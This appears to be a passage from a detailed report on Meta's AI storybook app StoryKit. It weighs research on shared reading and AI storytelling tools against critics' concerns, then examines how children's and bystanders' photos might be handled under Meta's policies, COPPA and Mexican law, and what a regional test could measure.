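That result comes from only 12 studies that compared shared reading with another activity, so the true effect could plausibly be as high as 0.21. Some of the other activities also involved a lot of language, such as talking in detail about past events. Programs most often lasted six to eight weeks, and Noble and colleagues caution against concluding from such short programs that shared reading has no real benefit.

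Dowdall, Melendez-Torres and colleagues, in *Shared Picture Book Reading Interventions for Child Language Development*, found larger effects in 19 randomized trials that trained parents to share picture books with children aged one to six. The effect was 0.41 on the language children used and 0.26 on the language they understood, though programs with little training or reading had minimal effects. The effect on how well parents shared books was much larger, at 1.01, so parents can evidently learn to do this better.

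The evidence for dialogic reading is mixed. *Home-based shared book reading interventions and children’s language skills*, a meta-analysis of 30 randomized trials, concludes that programs encouraging parents to read were often ineffective and that only dialogic reading had consistently positive results. An older meta-analysis cited in *Interactive Elaborative Storytelling* put the effect of dialogic reading at 0.42 on vocabulary in general and 0.59 on the words children use. Noble and colleagues suspect that the older meta-analysis overestimates the benefit because it includes experiments that did not test the children beforehand. In their own analysis, dialogic programs did not do significantly better than other programs. A dialogic program is still a reasonable choice for a parent, since asking questions costs nothing.

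This research is more about reading and talking than about inventing stories. Noble and colleagues excluded storytelling without a book, and the parents in these trials were sharing picture books. A parent who reads StoryKit's text aloud and discusses it is doing much the same thing as those parents.

There is a little evidence that children benefit from making up stories themselves. *Reading Picture Books With Elements of Positive Psychology* cites a study in which hearing stories and making them up both improved the structure, length and originality of young children's own stories. Children may also learn from watching a parent make up a story, but the study does not test this.

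Parents can also help a child's vocabulary without stories. *Effectiveness of Caregiver‐Mediated Spoken Language Interventions for Children Under Five* cites a meta-analysis in which parents' use of play and daily routines had an average effect of 0.50 on the words children used, compared with 0.37 for shared reading. The results for play varied much more between studies. Still, a mother who rarely tells stories but talks with her son in the bath may give him much of the same benefit.

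### When a recording does the reading

Experiments that compare a machine with an adult reader address the critics' concern more directly. In *Can the computer replace the adult for storybook reading?*, Takacs, Swart and Bus (2014) combined 29 of these experiments, with 1,272 children aged 3 to 11. In each, some children heard a story with multimedia features, such as animation, music or sound effects, and others heard it in a more traditional form. Positive numbers in the table mean that the multimedia story did better.

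| Traditional story | Both measures | Understanding the story | Learning words |
|---|---|---|---|
| With an adult's support | −0.02 | −0.07 | 0.00 |
| Without an adult's support | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.30 |

On these two measures, children learned about as much from a multimedia story on their own as from a traditional story with a supportive adult. This strongly suggests that children don't need an adult to follow a story.

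However, Takacs and colleagues counted an adult as supportive only if the adult interacted with the child about the story. Adults who only read the words aloud are in the second row of the table, along with radio-style recordings and computers that narrated still pictures. The adult's contribution to learning therefore seems to come more from conversation than from the live voice. A parent who reads StoryKit's text aloud without discussing it may not teach the child more words than the app's narrator would.

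StoryKit may also lack the features that made the multimedia stories effective. Takacs and colleagues attribute those stories' success to moving pictures and sounds, which can show what words mean. An animation of somebody fanning a fire explains "fanning" better than a still picture does. None of the July reports mentions animation in StoryKit's picture book. In several of the experiments, the *traditional* story, which did worse, was a computer reading aloud over still pictures. The audiobook is even closer to the radio-style recordings. The finding that a machine can match an adult therefore applies poorly to both of StoryKit's narrated formats.

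It also has little evidence about parents. Of the 14 studies with a supportive adult, 11 used researchers, two used teachers and only one used parents. That one compared 23 children who used an interactive DVD book alone with 12 who read a printed book with a parent, and found almost no difference in understanding (effect size −0.06). Takacs and colleagues suggest that parents might do better than researchers because they can connect the story with the child's own life. For example, a father might know that his daughter was afraid of the swimming pool last week and mention it when Pip reaches the cave.

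The experiments didn't measure the child's enthusiasm for reading or relationship with the parent. Takacs and colleagues say that sharing a book with an adult may have advantages in both areas. The critics are mainly concerned with closeness, so a vocabulary test can't show whether they are right.

### Reading together from a screen

A parent can still sit with the child while the app narrates, but the device may change what they talk about. *Narrative Potential of Picture-Book Apps* cites a study by Miosga of children aged two and three. With a digital book, adults talked more about the device and less about the story than with a printed one, and they responded less to the child's emotions.

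Older children may react differently. *Reading Touch Screen Storybooks with Mothers Negatively Affects 7-Year-Old Readers’ Comprehension* found that touch-screen books reduced comprehension but enriched emotional engagement. It cites a study of four-year-olds in which parents spent time helping with an e-book's interactive features and explained fewer words, but otherwise talked much as they did with print. The children understood both versions equally well.

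Much of the trouble seems to come from buttons and games. In StoryKit's picture book the reader only swipes, so it should cause less trouble. Parents can also read the story from a printed PDF, without a phone.

A screen can also encourage conversation. *Exploring Chinese middle-class parents’ challenges and coping strategies of dialogic reading* describes an experiment with 32 American parents and their children in which an e-book character called Ramone demonstrated dialogic reading. Parents who used this e-book talked significantly more than those in the control groups. StoryKit could do something similar by putting a question at the bottom of a page for the parent to ask, such as what Pip might find in the cave. This small change would add to the conversation, which is the part of storytelling that the research supports best.

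### An AI storyteller that follows the child's gaze

A parent looking at a picture book with a child can see what has caught the child's attention and talk about it, which a recording can't do. Wu, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Gaze-Informed Proactive AI Assistance for Children Exploring Picture Books*, tried to give a computer this ability. Their assistant, Ollie, tracks the child's eyes with a camera-like device. When the child's gaze settles on one part of a picture, a language model makes up a short piece of a story about it, connects it with another part of the picture and ends on a question or other hook.

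Wu and colleagues tested Ollie in German with 22 children aged five to eight, in a laboratory or a kindergarten. Each child explored six crowded scenes in a session of about an hour. Ollie followed the child's gaze in three of the scenes and picked parts of the picture at random in the other three. While Ollie narrated the first area, children looked at that area for an average of 6.5 seconds when Ollie had followed their gaze and 1.7 seconds when it had chosen at random. Fifteen of the 22 children preferred the version that followed their gaze.

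This experiment compares two machines, so it can't show how Ollie compares with a parent. The children's opinions are only weak evidence. Fourteen said they didn't usually read picture books with a parent. Of the other eight, three preferred Ollie's storytelling, two preferred their parent's, and three thought they were about equal. A child may also be more enthusiastic after an hour with a new gadget than after months of using it.

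The 16 parents who took part were more cautious than the children. Seven said they would not consider using such an assistant in daily reading, six said they would, and three were unsure. The most common concerns were screen time and losing interaction with their child, and some stressed that reading together is a way to bond. Those in favor generally saw Ollie as a supplement for times when a parent is busy or the child is reading alone. Some suggested using it for listening at bedtime.

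Almost every parent preferred the version that followed the child's gaze, but many who could see that it worked better still did not want it to take over reading at home. They were answering a hypothetical question after one session, though, and people don't always do what they predict, so a parent who says no in a laboratory might still use such a tool on an evening when dinner is late.

### When the child helps to invent the story

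StoryKit's adult user makes the three choices, so the child can contribute only if the parent asks. In *Tinker Tales* (Choi, Hong and colleagues, 2026), a system for children aged six to eight, the child makes the choices and keeps adding to the story. The system combines a board, toys containing electronic chips and a talking phone app. The child first chooses characters, such as a bear or a frog. At each of four stages of the plot, the child scans tokens for a place, an object and an emotion. A language model then drafts that part of the story, asks the child about it and revises the draft.

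Ten children in the United States used the system at home, in sessions averaging 32 minutes. In one session, the AI asked specific questions about events, reasons and feelings. In another, it only invited the child to add something. Choi and colleagues counted how often the children's replies contributed to the story.

| What the AI asked | Replies that added to the story |
|---|---|
| What else the characters might do | 90% |
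| Why something happened | 100% |
| How the characters feel | 62% |
| Whether the child would like to add anything | 37% |

When the characters met a sleeping dragon, for example, one child decided that Rabbit would scream and wake it. The AI then asked how each character felt, and the child said Rabbit and Lion were frightened but Bear wanted to be friends with the dragon. The next draft included all of this. The AI fully used the children's ideas in 90% of cases and partly used them in the rest. Children spoke up when it got something wrong, as when one objected that they had never said "soda".

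With only ten children, the exact percentages are uncertain, but the difference between a specific question and a vague invitation is large. This makes sense, because a child can simply answer no to "Would you like to add something?" Parents can ask specific questions without buying a talking board. Before making a story about Pip, a mother could ask her son why the rabbit went to the palace and type his answer into the app.

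Choi and colleagues did not compare the AI with a parent. They recorded no sound or video, to protect the families' privacy, so their transcripts can't show whether a child laughed or looked to a parent for help. Compared with StoryKit, Tinker Tales leaves more of the inventing to the child but takes over more of the conversation. Critics might prefer it if they care most about imagination, but might find it worse if they care most about time with a parent.

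### When parents write and edit with AI

AutiHero, the story system for parents of autistic children, gives the adult more to do. The parent can correct a story before reading it with the child on a tablet, and the child decides whether the hero behaves well or badly. After a bad choice, a friend is unhappy and the story offers a way to put things right. The family can also go back and try the other path.

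In the two-week study by Lee and colleagues, 16 parents in South Korea each made between 6 and 26 stories for children aged 7 to 12, with an average of nearly 14. Some worked on their phones in spare moments, such as while waiting for a therapy session to finish. On average, the families read for 5.2 minutes and finished 4.25 stories a day, or little more than a minute per story. The stories were short, but this pace leaves little time for long conversations while reading.

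Parents reported talking with their children more and thinking about them more. One parent, whose child has limited speech, said the stories gave them something to talk about. Another said making a story was a chance to see things from the child's point of view. A third said she could use the story to discuss right and wrong when she would normally have nagged. In an exit survey, parents said their own response had become more positive for 82% of the behaviors they had written about, and the child's behavior had improved for 76%.

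These figures come from parents who volunteered for the study and put work into the stories, and there was no control group. Some of the behaviors would probably have improved anyway. The comments are more useful as evidence of how a parent can benefit from an app that does most of the writing. The parents could think about what their child found difficult without inventing every sentence.

StoryKit may produce less of this benefit because it requires less effort from parents. A parent using AutiHero describes a real problem, such as taking turns at the playground, and checks whether the story deals with it, while a parent using StoryKit can pick "kindness" and press a button. Meta presents the lack of effort as an advantage, and on many evenings it is, but some of the effort AutiHero requires may have been what helped the parents in South Korea.

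### What the family would have done otherwise

The third premise is the hardest to test, because it depends on what the parent would have done that evening without the app. The 22 children who met Ollie provide a little evidence. Wu and colleagues recruited only children who looked at picture books at least once a week, alone or with a parent, but nearly two-thirds said they didn't usually do so with a parent. Some were seven or eight and may have preferred to read alone, and the sample is far too small to describe families in general. A better estimate would require a large survey with separate questions about reading aloud and making up stories, since a parent who does one every night may never do the other.

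A StoryKit story can also replace different things on different evenings. Suppose a mother makes up a story on two evenings a week, reads a library book on three, and is too tired for either on the other two. If she uses StoryKit on the tired evenings, her child gets two extra stories. If she uses it instead of the library books and reads the text aloud, she reads as much as before, but the child hears a generated story instead of one that an author and an editor worked on. The app replaces her as the inventor only if she uses it on the evenings when she would have made up a story.

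Critics could reply that a parent who first uses the app on tired evenings may start using it on other evenings too, because it is just as convenient then, and that a parent who stops making up stories may get worse at it. This argument is plausible, and better than the claim that every generated story replaces a parent's. Testing it would require following families for months and recording what they did at bedtime before and after they got the app.

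### Parents who have less to lose

The critics assume that parents have the time, energy and confidence to tell stories. Not every parent does, as the title of Vivek's *Suck at bedtime stories?* (2026) implies. Several of the ten autism professionals whom Lee and colleagues interviewed before designing AutiHero said that caring for a child often leaves parents physically and emotionally exhausted. Asking these parents to be more creative at bedtime does not help them much.

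Being tired is a better reason to use the narrated formats than the other two. A parent with enough energy to read StoryKit's text from a phone could read a library book instead, which also doesn't require making up a story. With the audiobook, the parent can lie down beside the child and listen, and the two could talk about the story the next morning.

Parents who read with difficulty could benefit from the narrated formats too. They can listen with the child, look at the pictures and ask questions without reading. The read-aloud text and the PDF would be as hard for them as any other book. But these parents don't need an app to make up a story or tell one they remember from childhood. The critics prefer this kind of storytelling, and it may be easier for these parents than shared reading because it requires no reading.

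Some parents can read well but don't know how to share a book with a small child. *A shared reading intervention*, a study of caregivers in a South African township, cites earlier work finding that many adults avoid sharing books for this reason. Training had a large effect in the trials reviewed by Dowdall and colleagues, which suggests that teaching these parents would help. StoryKit gives them a story, but they would still need to learn how to share it.

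The case for generated stories is stronger for families whose language has few children's books, because a program that wrote well in that language would give them something they can't get from a shop or library. But languages with few books also tend to have less text to train a language model on. Even in German, which has plenty of text, parents who heard Ollie complained of grammatical mistakes, poor word choices and unnatural pronunciation. Parents who speak a language with few books would need to check the stories especially carefully. The July reports don't list StoryKit's languages. Stories that grandparents tell from memory may be better in the meantime, and StoryKit has no reported way to record them.

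If a child wants a story about her own toy rabbit, the library won't have one, so the realistic alternative to StoryKit is for a parent to make it up. This is where the app is most useful, and also most likely to replace stories the parent would have invented. But the parent can still do much of the work. He could ask his daughter where the rabbit is going and what it is afraid of, include her answers in the request, and choose the read-aloud version. If she interrupts to correct what the rabbit does, he can put down the phone and let her tell the rest.

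## What happens to photographs of children and relatives

A parent who wants a grandmother or a favorite stuffed rabbit in the story can give StoryKit a photograph. Meta has not explained what happens to that photograph. Its general policies, which probably cover the app, allow the company to keep what people give its AI features, have staff review it, train models on it and use it to choose advertisements. It is not known whether Meta does any of this with StoryKit photographs. The law mostly relies on the parent to protect the child, so it offers less protection to somebody else's child who appears in the picture.

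Suppose a mother in Mexico opens StoryKit and photographs her four-year-old daughter, Ana, holding a stuffed rabbit at the kitchen table. The picture also shows Mateo, the neighbors' son, sitting next to Ana.

### What the privacy label covers

Besides photos and videos, StoryKit's App Store privacy label lists contact details, identifiers such as account or device numbers, and usage data, which records what a person does in the app. PCWPlus reports that Meta may link all of these to the user.

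Developers fill in these labels themselves, according to Apple's *About privacy information on the App Store*, and Google has them do the same for a similar section in Google Play. "Linked" means that the developer ties the data to a person's account, device or personal details. To declare data "not linked," a developer must remove direct identifiers before collecting it and avoid reconnecting it later. Ana's photograph may therefore be connected to her mother's account or phone.

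Apple asks developers to cover every version of an app and every region in its privacy label, so some items may not apply to a particular user. If a mother only describes a child in words, for example, the app has no photo to collect. Apple also puts photos and videos in a single category, so the mention of videos doesn't show that StoryKit records any.

The label suggests that Meta keeps photos for at least a while. Apple's instructions to developers define collecting as sending data off the device and keeping access to it for longer than the app needs to answer the request. If Meta used Ana's photo to draw the character and discarded it at once, it would not have to list photos. But a cautious developer might also list more than it collects.

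Apple's privacy labels have a separate heading for data used to track people, and PCWPlus does not report whether StoryKit's label includes it. Apple defines tracking as combining an app's data with data from other companies' apps, websites or offline properties for advertising, or sharing the app's data with a data broker. Meta owns Instagram, so using StoryKit data to choose an Instagram ad would not by itself count as tracking.

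### Whether Meta's general policies apply

Meta's *Terms of Service* apply to Facebook, Messenger and its other apps unless Meta expressly states that separate terms apply. The *Provision record* on ConductAtlas, a website that records changes to companies' policies, quotes a further Meta clause under which the Meta AI Terms also apply to anyone who uses Meta's AI products and features.

According to the expanded text on ConductAtlas, the privacy policy covers "AI at Meta", the company's collective name for its generative AI features. StoryKit generates text and pictures, so it appears to fit that description, although the policy does not name it.

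Meta has applied its main data policy to experimental apps before. In 2020, when the company was still called Facebook, it listed apps from its experimental NPE Team among the products covered by that policy. The list left out Messenger Kids, a messaging app for children, because it had its own policy. Meta could have written a separate policy for StoryKit too, but none of the July reports quotes one.

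Meta also revised its privacy policy during the test. The new version took effect on 23 July 2026, two days after the first report about StoryKit. ConductAtlas compares it with the December 2025 version. Meta announced new details about AI agents and personalized AI experiences, but many of the other changes are only in wording. Meta's *Privacy Policy* (2025) already allowed the company to use people's interactions to develop AI.

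### From the kitchen table to the finished character

The label indicates that StoryKit may upload photos from the phone. A photo file can contain hidden information about when and where it was taken, and Meta's policy covers this kind of information, according to ConductAtlas. StoryKit may remove the location before sending the picture, but no one has reported whether it does. Ana's mother can at least use another app to crop Mateo out before she adds the photo to StoryKit.

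**Analysis.** The app then has to work out what Ana looks like. It could give the photo directly to an image generator, have another model describe it in words, or convert it into an *embedding*, a list of numbers representing visual features.

Meta used embeddings, which are sets of numbers, for an earlier feature that placed users in imagined scenes. According to Meta's *AI Disclosures* (2024), the feature made an embedding from the user's photos each time it generated an image and deleted the embedding within a few seconds. Meta said that this was not facial recognition and that nobody could use the embedding to identify the person. However, the same document allowed Meta to use the original photos later, for example to evaluate how well the technology had worked.

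Meta's AI terms are broader. Futurism's *Shady Intent* quotes them in an article about a Facebook feature that uploads pictures from the user's phone. People who accept the terms agree that Meta will analyze the images they share, "including facial features", and may "retain and use" the information. If these terms apply to StoryKit, they would allow the app to analyze Ana's face, but they don't show which method it uses.

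Finished books go into a private library that other users can't see, though Meta may be able to. It is unclear from the reports whether the library is stored only on the phone or also on Meta's servers.

StoryKit presumably needs some reference picture of Ana until it has illustrated the last page, and longer if her mother can use the character again. That picture could be a cartoon likeness, like the one AdaptED Stories reuses, instead of the photograph. The app could then delete the photo as soon as the drawing was ready.

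Meta's *Privacy Policy* (2026) sets no fixed period for keeping information. Meta decides case by case, keeping information as long as necessary to provide its products, meet legal obligations or protect its own or others' interests. One factor it considers is how a feature works, so StoryKit photos might have a short limit that Meta hasn't published.

The policy also allows people, as well as programs, to review information. Clark (2023), a product director at Meta, writes in *Privacy Matters* that reviewers look at interactions with AI features to improve the models and make them less likely to reveal personal information. A reviewer could in principle see the picture of Ana and Mateo, but no report shows that anyone reviews StoryKit's photos.

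Meta's 2026 policy allows it to use interactions with its AI features to develop and improve AI for its own products and for third parties. The expanded policy text counts prompts, including any media in them, as interactions. If the policy covers StoryKit, it allows Meta to train on Ana's picture, though nobody has reported that Meta has done so.

Clark says that Meta does not train AI on private messages with friends and family unless someone in the chat chooses to share them with its AI. Parents could easily misunderstand this assurance, because a family photo on a phone may be just as private as such a message, but uploading it to an AI feature is a way of sharing it. Clark adds that Meta trains its models to limit the chance that one person's private information appears in answers to another, but such a leak is still possible.

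Meta offers general tools for deleting information, and people who used the earlier image feature could delete their photos in its settings. The July reports don't describe a similar option in StoryKit. Deleting a book might remove its pages but leave the original photo, the character or a record of the request.

Training makes deletion harder because a trained model usually has no separate part containing information about Ana that its developers can remove. Meta's form for objecting to AI training has a similar limit. When somebody objects, Meta says it will stop using their public information and AI interactions for *future* development of generative models. It warns that it may still process information about people who object or who don't use its products.

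### How a free app without ads can still affect advertising

Meta says StoryKit has no advertisements. This is different from promising not to use the stories for advertising, though a parent might read it that way.

Since 16 December 2025, Meta has used people's interactions with its AI features to personalize posts and ads on its platforms. Meta (2025) gives the example of a user who chats with Meta AI about hiking and later sees hiking groups or ads for boots. If StoryKit falls under the same policy, a mother who makes several stories about a girl's first day at school might start seeing ads for backpacks on Instagram, though StoryKit itself would still have no ads.

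Meta says in the announcement that it doesn't use conversations about health, religion, political views, sexual orientation or several other sensitive subjects to show people ads. A story that prepares Ana for an operation therefore shouldn't be used for ads, but starting school is not on the list. For other kinds of personalization, Meta reserves the right to use specially protected information that people provide.

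The effect may depend on how the mother signs in. Meta says it uses information across accounts that a person has connected in the same Accounts Center, but none of the July reports explains whether StoryKit requires a Meta account. It is also unclear whether Meta would look for advertising interests in a photo, because the announcement discusses voice and text, while the policy includes media in AI interactions. Meta was introducing the change in "most regions" and did not list them.

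Writing for the Open Terms Archive, a project that tracks online services' terms, Naidu (2025) notes in *Facebook now uses AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads* that Facebook will also record what other people tell its AI about a user. This related change affects people who never open the app. Ana's mother is the customer, so advertising is one reason to collect information about her, but Mateo and his parents are in the records only because of somebody else's story.

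### Who can consent for Mateo

Ana's mother can decide whether to use Ana's picture, although it would be reasonable to ask Ana too. A grandfather can decide for himself. Mateo's parents would normally decide for him, but they may not know that the photo exists.

Meta dealt with this problem differently in its earlier image feature, where users had to promise that every photo showed only themselves. In its AI verification terms, Meta (2025) required the same promise for photos that users add to improve AI images of themselves. The software compared those photos with live pictures of the user to confirm that they showed the same person.

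StoryKit cannot sensibly use this rule, because Meta invites parents to photograph a favorite toy *or person*. It could instead ask parents to confirm that they have permission from everyone in the photo or, for a child, from the child's parent. It could also detect a second face and offer to crop it out. No report describes either step.

A confirmation would make the mother responsible without telling Mateo's parents anything. Cropping him out protects him better if it happens on the phone, because Meta then never receives his picture. If the mother wants Mateo in the story as Ana's friend, she would have to ask his parents, and asking only whether he can be in a bedtime story would not tell them that Meta would receive his picture.

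### The US children's privacy rule

The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) is a US law that protects children under 13. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency that enforces it, says its COPPA rule is meant to put parents in control of what online services collect *from* their children. Services covered by the rule must publish their data practices, notify parents and generally get a parent's verifiable consent.

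Whether COPPA covers a photograph of a child depends mostly on whether the company collects it from the child or from an adult. The FTC's *Frequently Asked Questions*, in a version archived in 2012, says COPPA does not apply to information about children that a company collects from parents or other adults. Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog, reports that the FTC later extended this explanation to photos that adults upload in a part of a service not aimed at children.

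The FTC amended its rule in 2025, and most companies had until 22 April 2026 to comply. The amended rule adds biometric identifiers, such as facial templates, to the definition of personal information. It also forbids companies from keeping children's information indefinitely and requires separate consent for some disclosures to third parties. But it still defines collection as gathering personal information from a child, so these protections don't cover a photo just because it shows a child.

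| Who supplies the photo | Whom it shows | Whether COPPA covers it |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's mother | Ana | Generally no |
| Ana's mother | Mateo | Generally no |
| Ana | Ana or Mateo | Yes, if the service is directed to children or Meta knows that a child is using it |

The rule makes sense for Ana's own picture, because Congress wanted parents to control what happens to their children's information and her mother has made a choice. It makes much less sense for Mateo, whose parents haven't made one.

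The last row could matter in practice, because a four-year-old can tap a camera button. The FTC's *Complying with COPPA* explains that the rule also applies to general-audience services whose operators actually know they are collecting information from children under 13. Meta can argue that StoryKit is for adults and has a PIN. A critic could point to the illustrated stories, the music and the 4+ store rating, since subject matter and visual style help determine whether a service is directed to children.

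After her mother has made the book, Ana might swipe through it herself while the app records identifiers and usage data. Device identifiers can be personal information under the COPPA rule, though it has exceptions for some internal uses. The rule might therefore cover data collected while Ana reads the story, even if it doesn't cover the photograph used to make it.

COPPA could still apply to StoryKit even though the app was not available in the United States in July. Under FTC guidance, the rule also covers US-based services that collect information from children abroad. The FTC can also act against a company that breaks its own privacy promises, which is one reason a specific statement from Meta about StoryKit would be valuable.

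When parents create an account for a child aged 10 to 12, Meta directs them to a Parent Privacy Disclosure about the child's information (Meta, 2026). Ana has no account, so Meta may have records of her without her age triggering such a procedure.

### Mexican law

Mexico's Federal Law on the Protection of Personal Data Held by Private Parties took effect on 21 March 2025, replacing a 2010 law. It protects information about any identified or identifiable person, whether or not that person supplied it, and in this respect it is broader than COPPA. A recognizable photograph of Ana or Mateo can therefore be personal data even when an adult uploads it.

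The law exempts people who collect and store data only for personal use, with no commercial purpose or intention to publish it. That should cover a mother who keeps a family photo on her phone. But a company that processes the same photo for its app has to provide a privacy notice, use the data only for the purposes in that notice, and get consent unless an exception applies.

Tacit consent is usually enough, and a person can give it by not objecting after the company makes its notice available. Sensitive data requires express written consent. The law's examples include health, genetic information and ethnic origin, but the list is open-ended, so lawyers could argue about whether it covers a numerical description of a face.

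Tacit consent works badly for Mateo, the neighbors' child, because his parents can't object to a notice they have never seen. Parents generally represent their young children under Mexican civil law, so Ana's mother can act for Ana but has no general authority to act for Mateo. Mexico's general law on children's rights separately recognizes a child's right to privacy and data protection, which strengthens the argument for asking Mateo's parents for consent.

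The 2025 law also gives people rights to access their data, correct it, have it deleted and object to its use. Mateo's parents could ask Meta to delete the picture if they learned about it. But they would need to identify the picture, which Meta would probably have stored under Ana's mother's account, without Mateo's name.

If the company refused, they could complain to the Anticorruption and Good Governance Secretariat. This government ministry took over data protection from INAI, an independent institute that Mexico abolished in the same reform. How the ministry would treat a StoryKit photo is untested. Its authority over a service run from abroad could also be disputed, since Meta's terms name the California-based Meta Platforms, Inc., as the provider.

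### Meta's record with children's data and other people's photos

Hall ended the first report on StoryKit with the opinion that the app would be well received if it came from "almost anyone but Meta." There are specific reasons for this opinion.

Ireland's Data Protection Commission, Meta's main privacy regulator in the European Union, fined the company €405 million in September 2022 over Instagram's treatment of children aged 13 to 17. Some had opened business accounts that publicly displayed their phone numbers or email addresses, and accounts were public by default. Meta said it had since changed these settings, disagreed with how the regulator calculated the fine and planned to appeal. The decision concerned public exposure of children's data, which an app with no social features largely avoids.

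Meta's older face recognition system is a closer comparison because it analyzed people in photos that others had uploaded. Meta settled a class action in Illinois for $650 million and, in July 2024, a case brought by Texas for $1.4 billion. Neither settlement was a court ruling that Meta had broken the law. Meta shut the system down in 2021 and promised to delete the face templates of more than a billion people.

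In both the 2024 and 2025 terms for Meta's newer photo features, users waive claims under the two state laws behind those settlements. The waiver covers claims by the user or on the user's behalf, so an equivalent waiver in StoryKit would not obviously prevent Mateo's parents from bringing a claim for him.

Meta's use of public photos for training also shows that a rule about users' ages can leave out children who appear in an adult's photos. According to a September 2024 report by The Verge, reproduced by TechYes, Meta's privacy director, Melinda Claybaugh, told an Australian inquiry that Meta did not collect training data from users under 18. When Senator Tony Sheldon asked about public photos of his children on his own account, she confirmed that Meta would use them. StoryKit's photos are not public posts, so her testimony does not establish what happens to them.

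Brazil's data protection authority suspended Meta's use of personal data for AI training in July 2024, partly because of the risk to children. It lifted the suspension at the end of August after Meta agreed to a plan that included better notice to users and kept data from accounts of people under 18 out of training for the time being. This concession again depended on whose account held the data.

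In May 2023, the FTC also alleged that Meta had misled parents about their control over whom their children could talk to in Messenger Kids. It proposed barring Meta from profiting from data on users under 18. Meta disputed the allegations and challenged the proceeding in court. An allegation is weaker evidence than the Irish regulator's finding, but StoryKit depends on the same kind of promise, that a parent is in control.

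### How far StoryKit's design helps

Several features Meta has described reduce the risks. An adult uses the app, so a child doesn't have to create an account or give information directly. The library is private, and the app has no feed where a stranger could find Ana's picture or write to her. Vivek is skeptical about giving Meta a child's photo, but he acknowledges that parental control and the lack of social features address some concerns about AI products for children.

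These features protect Ana mainly from other people. StoryKit has no feed where others could see her photo, but Meta can still store it. Meta could make the concerns about training and advertising easier to settle by stating that StoryKit deletes each photo once the character is ready and uses none of them to train models or choose ads. An outside audit could then check whether the app does this.

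The best protection in the design is that parents don't have to photograph anyone. They can describe the hero in words, such as "a girl with curly hair and red boots", though the character may look less like Ana. The description still goes to the app, so it is better to leave out her full name and school.

For a story about the rabbit, the mother can photograph it alone on an empty table. Meta would then receive no image of a child's face, and Mateo's parents would not need to consent. The story request might still reveal something about Ana, especially if the rabbit in the story is afraid of starting school.

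## What a limited test can tell Meta

During the test, Meta can count how many parents upload a photograph and how many only describe a character in words. It can't tell from the count whether a parent avoided the camera to protect a child's privacy or because the toy they wanted to photograph wasn't at hand. A limited test gives Meta a detailed record of what people do in the app, but much less information about why they do it or what happens after they put down the phone.

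### How a regional test works

A developer chooses which countries' app stores offer its app. Starting with one or a few countries gives the company real users while limiting the harm and bad publicity if something goes wrong. Meta does this often. Kuo (2026) reports in *Meta Platforms Quietly Releases New App for Facebook Groups* that when Meta released Forum, an app for Facebook Groups, in May 2026, a spokesperson said the company tests many products publicly to see what people find interesting and useful.

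Suppose that 10,000 parents in Mexico download StoryKit in its first month. The numbers below are invented, but Meta could collect the real figure for each.

| Measure | Invented result |
|---|---|
| Downloads | 10,000 |
| Parents who finish at least one story | 6,000 |
| Parents who make another story in the fourth week | 900 |
| Finished stories | 24,000 |
| Complaints about a story | 12 |
| Cost of generating everything, including abandoned drafts | $2,400 |

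Downloads mostly measure how appealing the idea sounds. The 4,000 parents who never finish a story may have found the app confusing or slow, or may only have been curious. Some may not live in Mexico, since Stuff told its readers they could try the app through the Mexican store.

Return visits are more informative. Here, 15% of the parents who finished a story (900 of 6,000) are still making new ones in the fourth week. That would be disappointing for an app meant for every bedtime, but respectable for one meant for occasions like a first day at school or a visit to the dentist. Meta would need to decide which kind of app it wants before looking at the figure.

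The cost per finished story is $2,400 ÷ 24,000, or 10 cents. With most apps, one more use costs the company almost nothing, but every new storybook requires new text, pictures and narration, so the families who make the most stories cost Meta the most. A family that made one every night would cost Meta $36.50 a year, while the App Store lists a year's subscription to *Storyleo*, a small story app, at $12.99.

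Complaints are the weakest of these measures. Some parents will delete the app instead of complaining, and others won't notice a problem. Even careful checking of every story would leave some doubt. If checkers examine n stories and find nothing unsuitable, the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with this result, p, comes from

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

For 24,000 stories, that is 1 in 8,000. To rule out a rate above 1 in 20,000, the rate in the earlier example of a good filter, Meta would have to check about 60,000 stories and find no failures.

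Meta can also compare two versions of the app by assigning parents to them at random. For example, each page might end with a question for the child in only one version. A difference in return visits between the groups would then be good evidence of the question's effect. But if each group had 3,000 parents and about 15% normally returned, the test could easily miss a difference smaller than two and a half percentage points.

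Meta's main apps don't have this problem. In the *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026), Meta's finance chief, Susan Li, credited one change to Instagram's video recommendations with a 0.15% increase in sessions. She also reported time spent and retention, the share of people who keep using a feature. Time spent would be a poor goal for StoryKit, because a parent may be happiest with a story that puts the child to sleep quickly.

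### What would need a designed study

The app can record that an audiobook played to the end, but not whether the child was listening, asleep or in another room. It can record even less about a printed book. A family that reads the same PDF every night for a month may look, in Meta's records, like a family that made one story and lost interest. This could lead Meta to favor narrated formats over those a parent reads, although research on shared reading supports conversation more than narration.

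To learn whether StoryKit affects children's language, Meta could recruit parents who want the app, give half of them access immediately and put the other half on a waiting list. Researchers would test the children's vocabulary before and after several months. A common rule of thumb gives the number of children needed in each group:

n ≈ 16 ÷ d²

Here d is the expected effect, measured in standard deviations. A study with the number of children the formula gives has about an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size. For an effect of 0.2, about what Noble and colleagues found for shared reading programs, each group needs 400 children. Meta could probably find 800 willing families, but it would also have to test the children and keep most of the families in the study, which takes far more work than counting downloads.

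The families on the waiting list would also need something else to do together, such as reading library books, to rule out an effect of extra attention.

To learn whether StoryKit replaces family storytelling, Meta could ask parents in both groups to keep a short diary of who told the bedtime story and whether it came from a book, the app or the parent's imagination. A cheaper method would be to ask parents, when they finish a story, what the family would have done that evening without StoryKit. Parents may guess wrong or give a flattering answer, but even a rough answer would be better evidence on this question than any number in the table.

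The choice of country also limits the results. iPhone owners in Mexico may be better off than the average Mexican family, and the model's Spanish stories may be better or worse than its English ones. Results from Mexico would be a reasonable guide to whether the app works, but a less certain one to whether parents in another country, such as Germany, would use it.

### Meta's other experiments

On 1 December, *Meta announces 12th new app of 2026* (Hutchinson, 2026) counted the events guide IRL as Meta's twelfth new app of the year. However, IRL isn't due until April 2027, as *Meta's 'IRL' makes Facebook events a dedicated app* (MobileSyrup, 2026) confirms.

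Several of the year's apps are standalone versions of existing parts of Facebook or Instagram. IBTimes UK's *Meta's New IRL App Revives a Facebook Idea* (2026) lists Forum, for Groups; Seller, for Marketplace; and Direct, a messaging app that Meta began testing in November. Other apps, like StoryKit, depend on generative AI. The table compares StoryKit with three of those apps and with an experiment inside the Meta AI app.

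| Experiment | What it does | Where Meta tested it | Last reported status |
|---|---|---|---|
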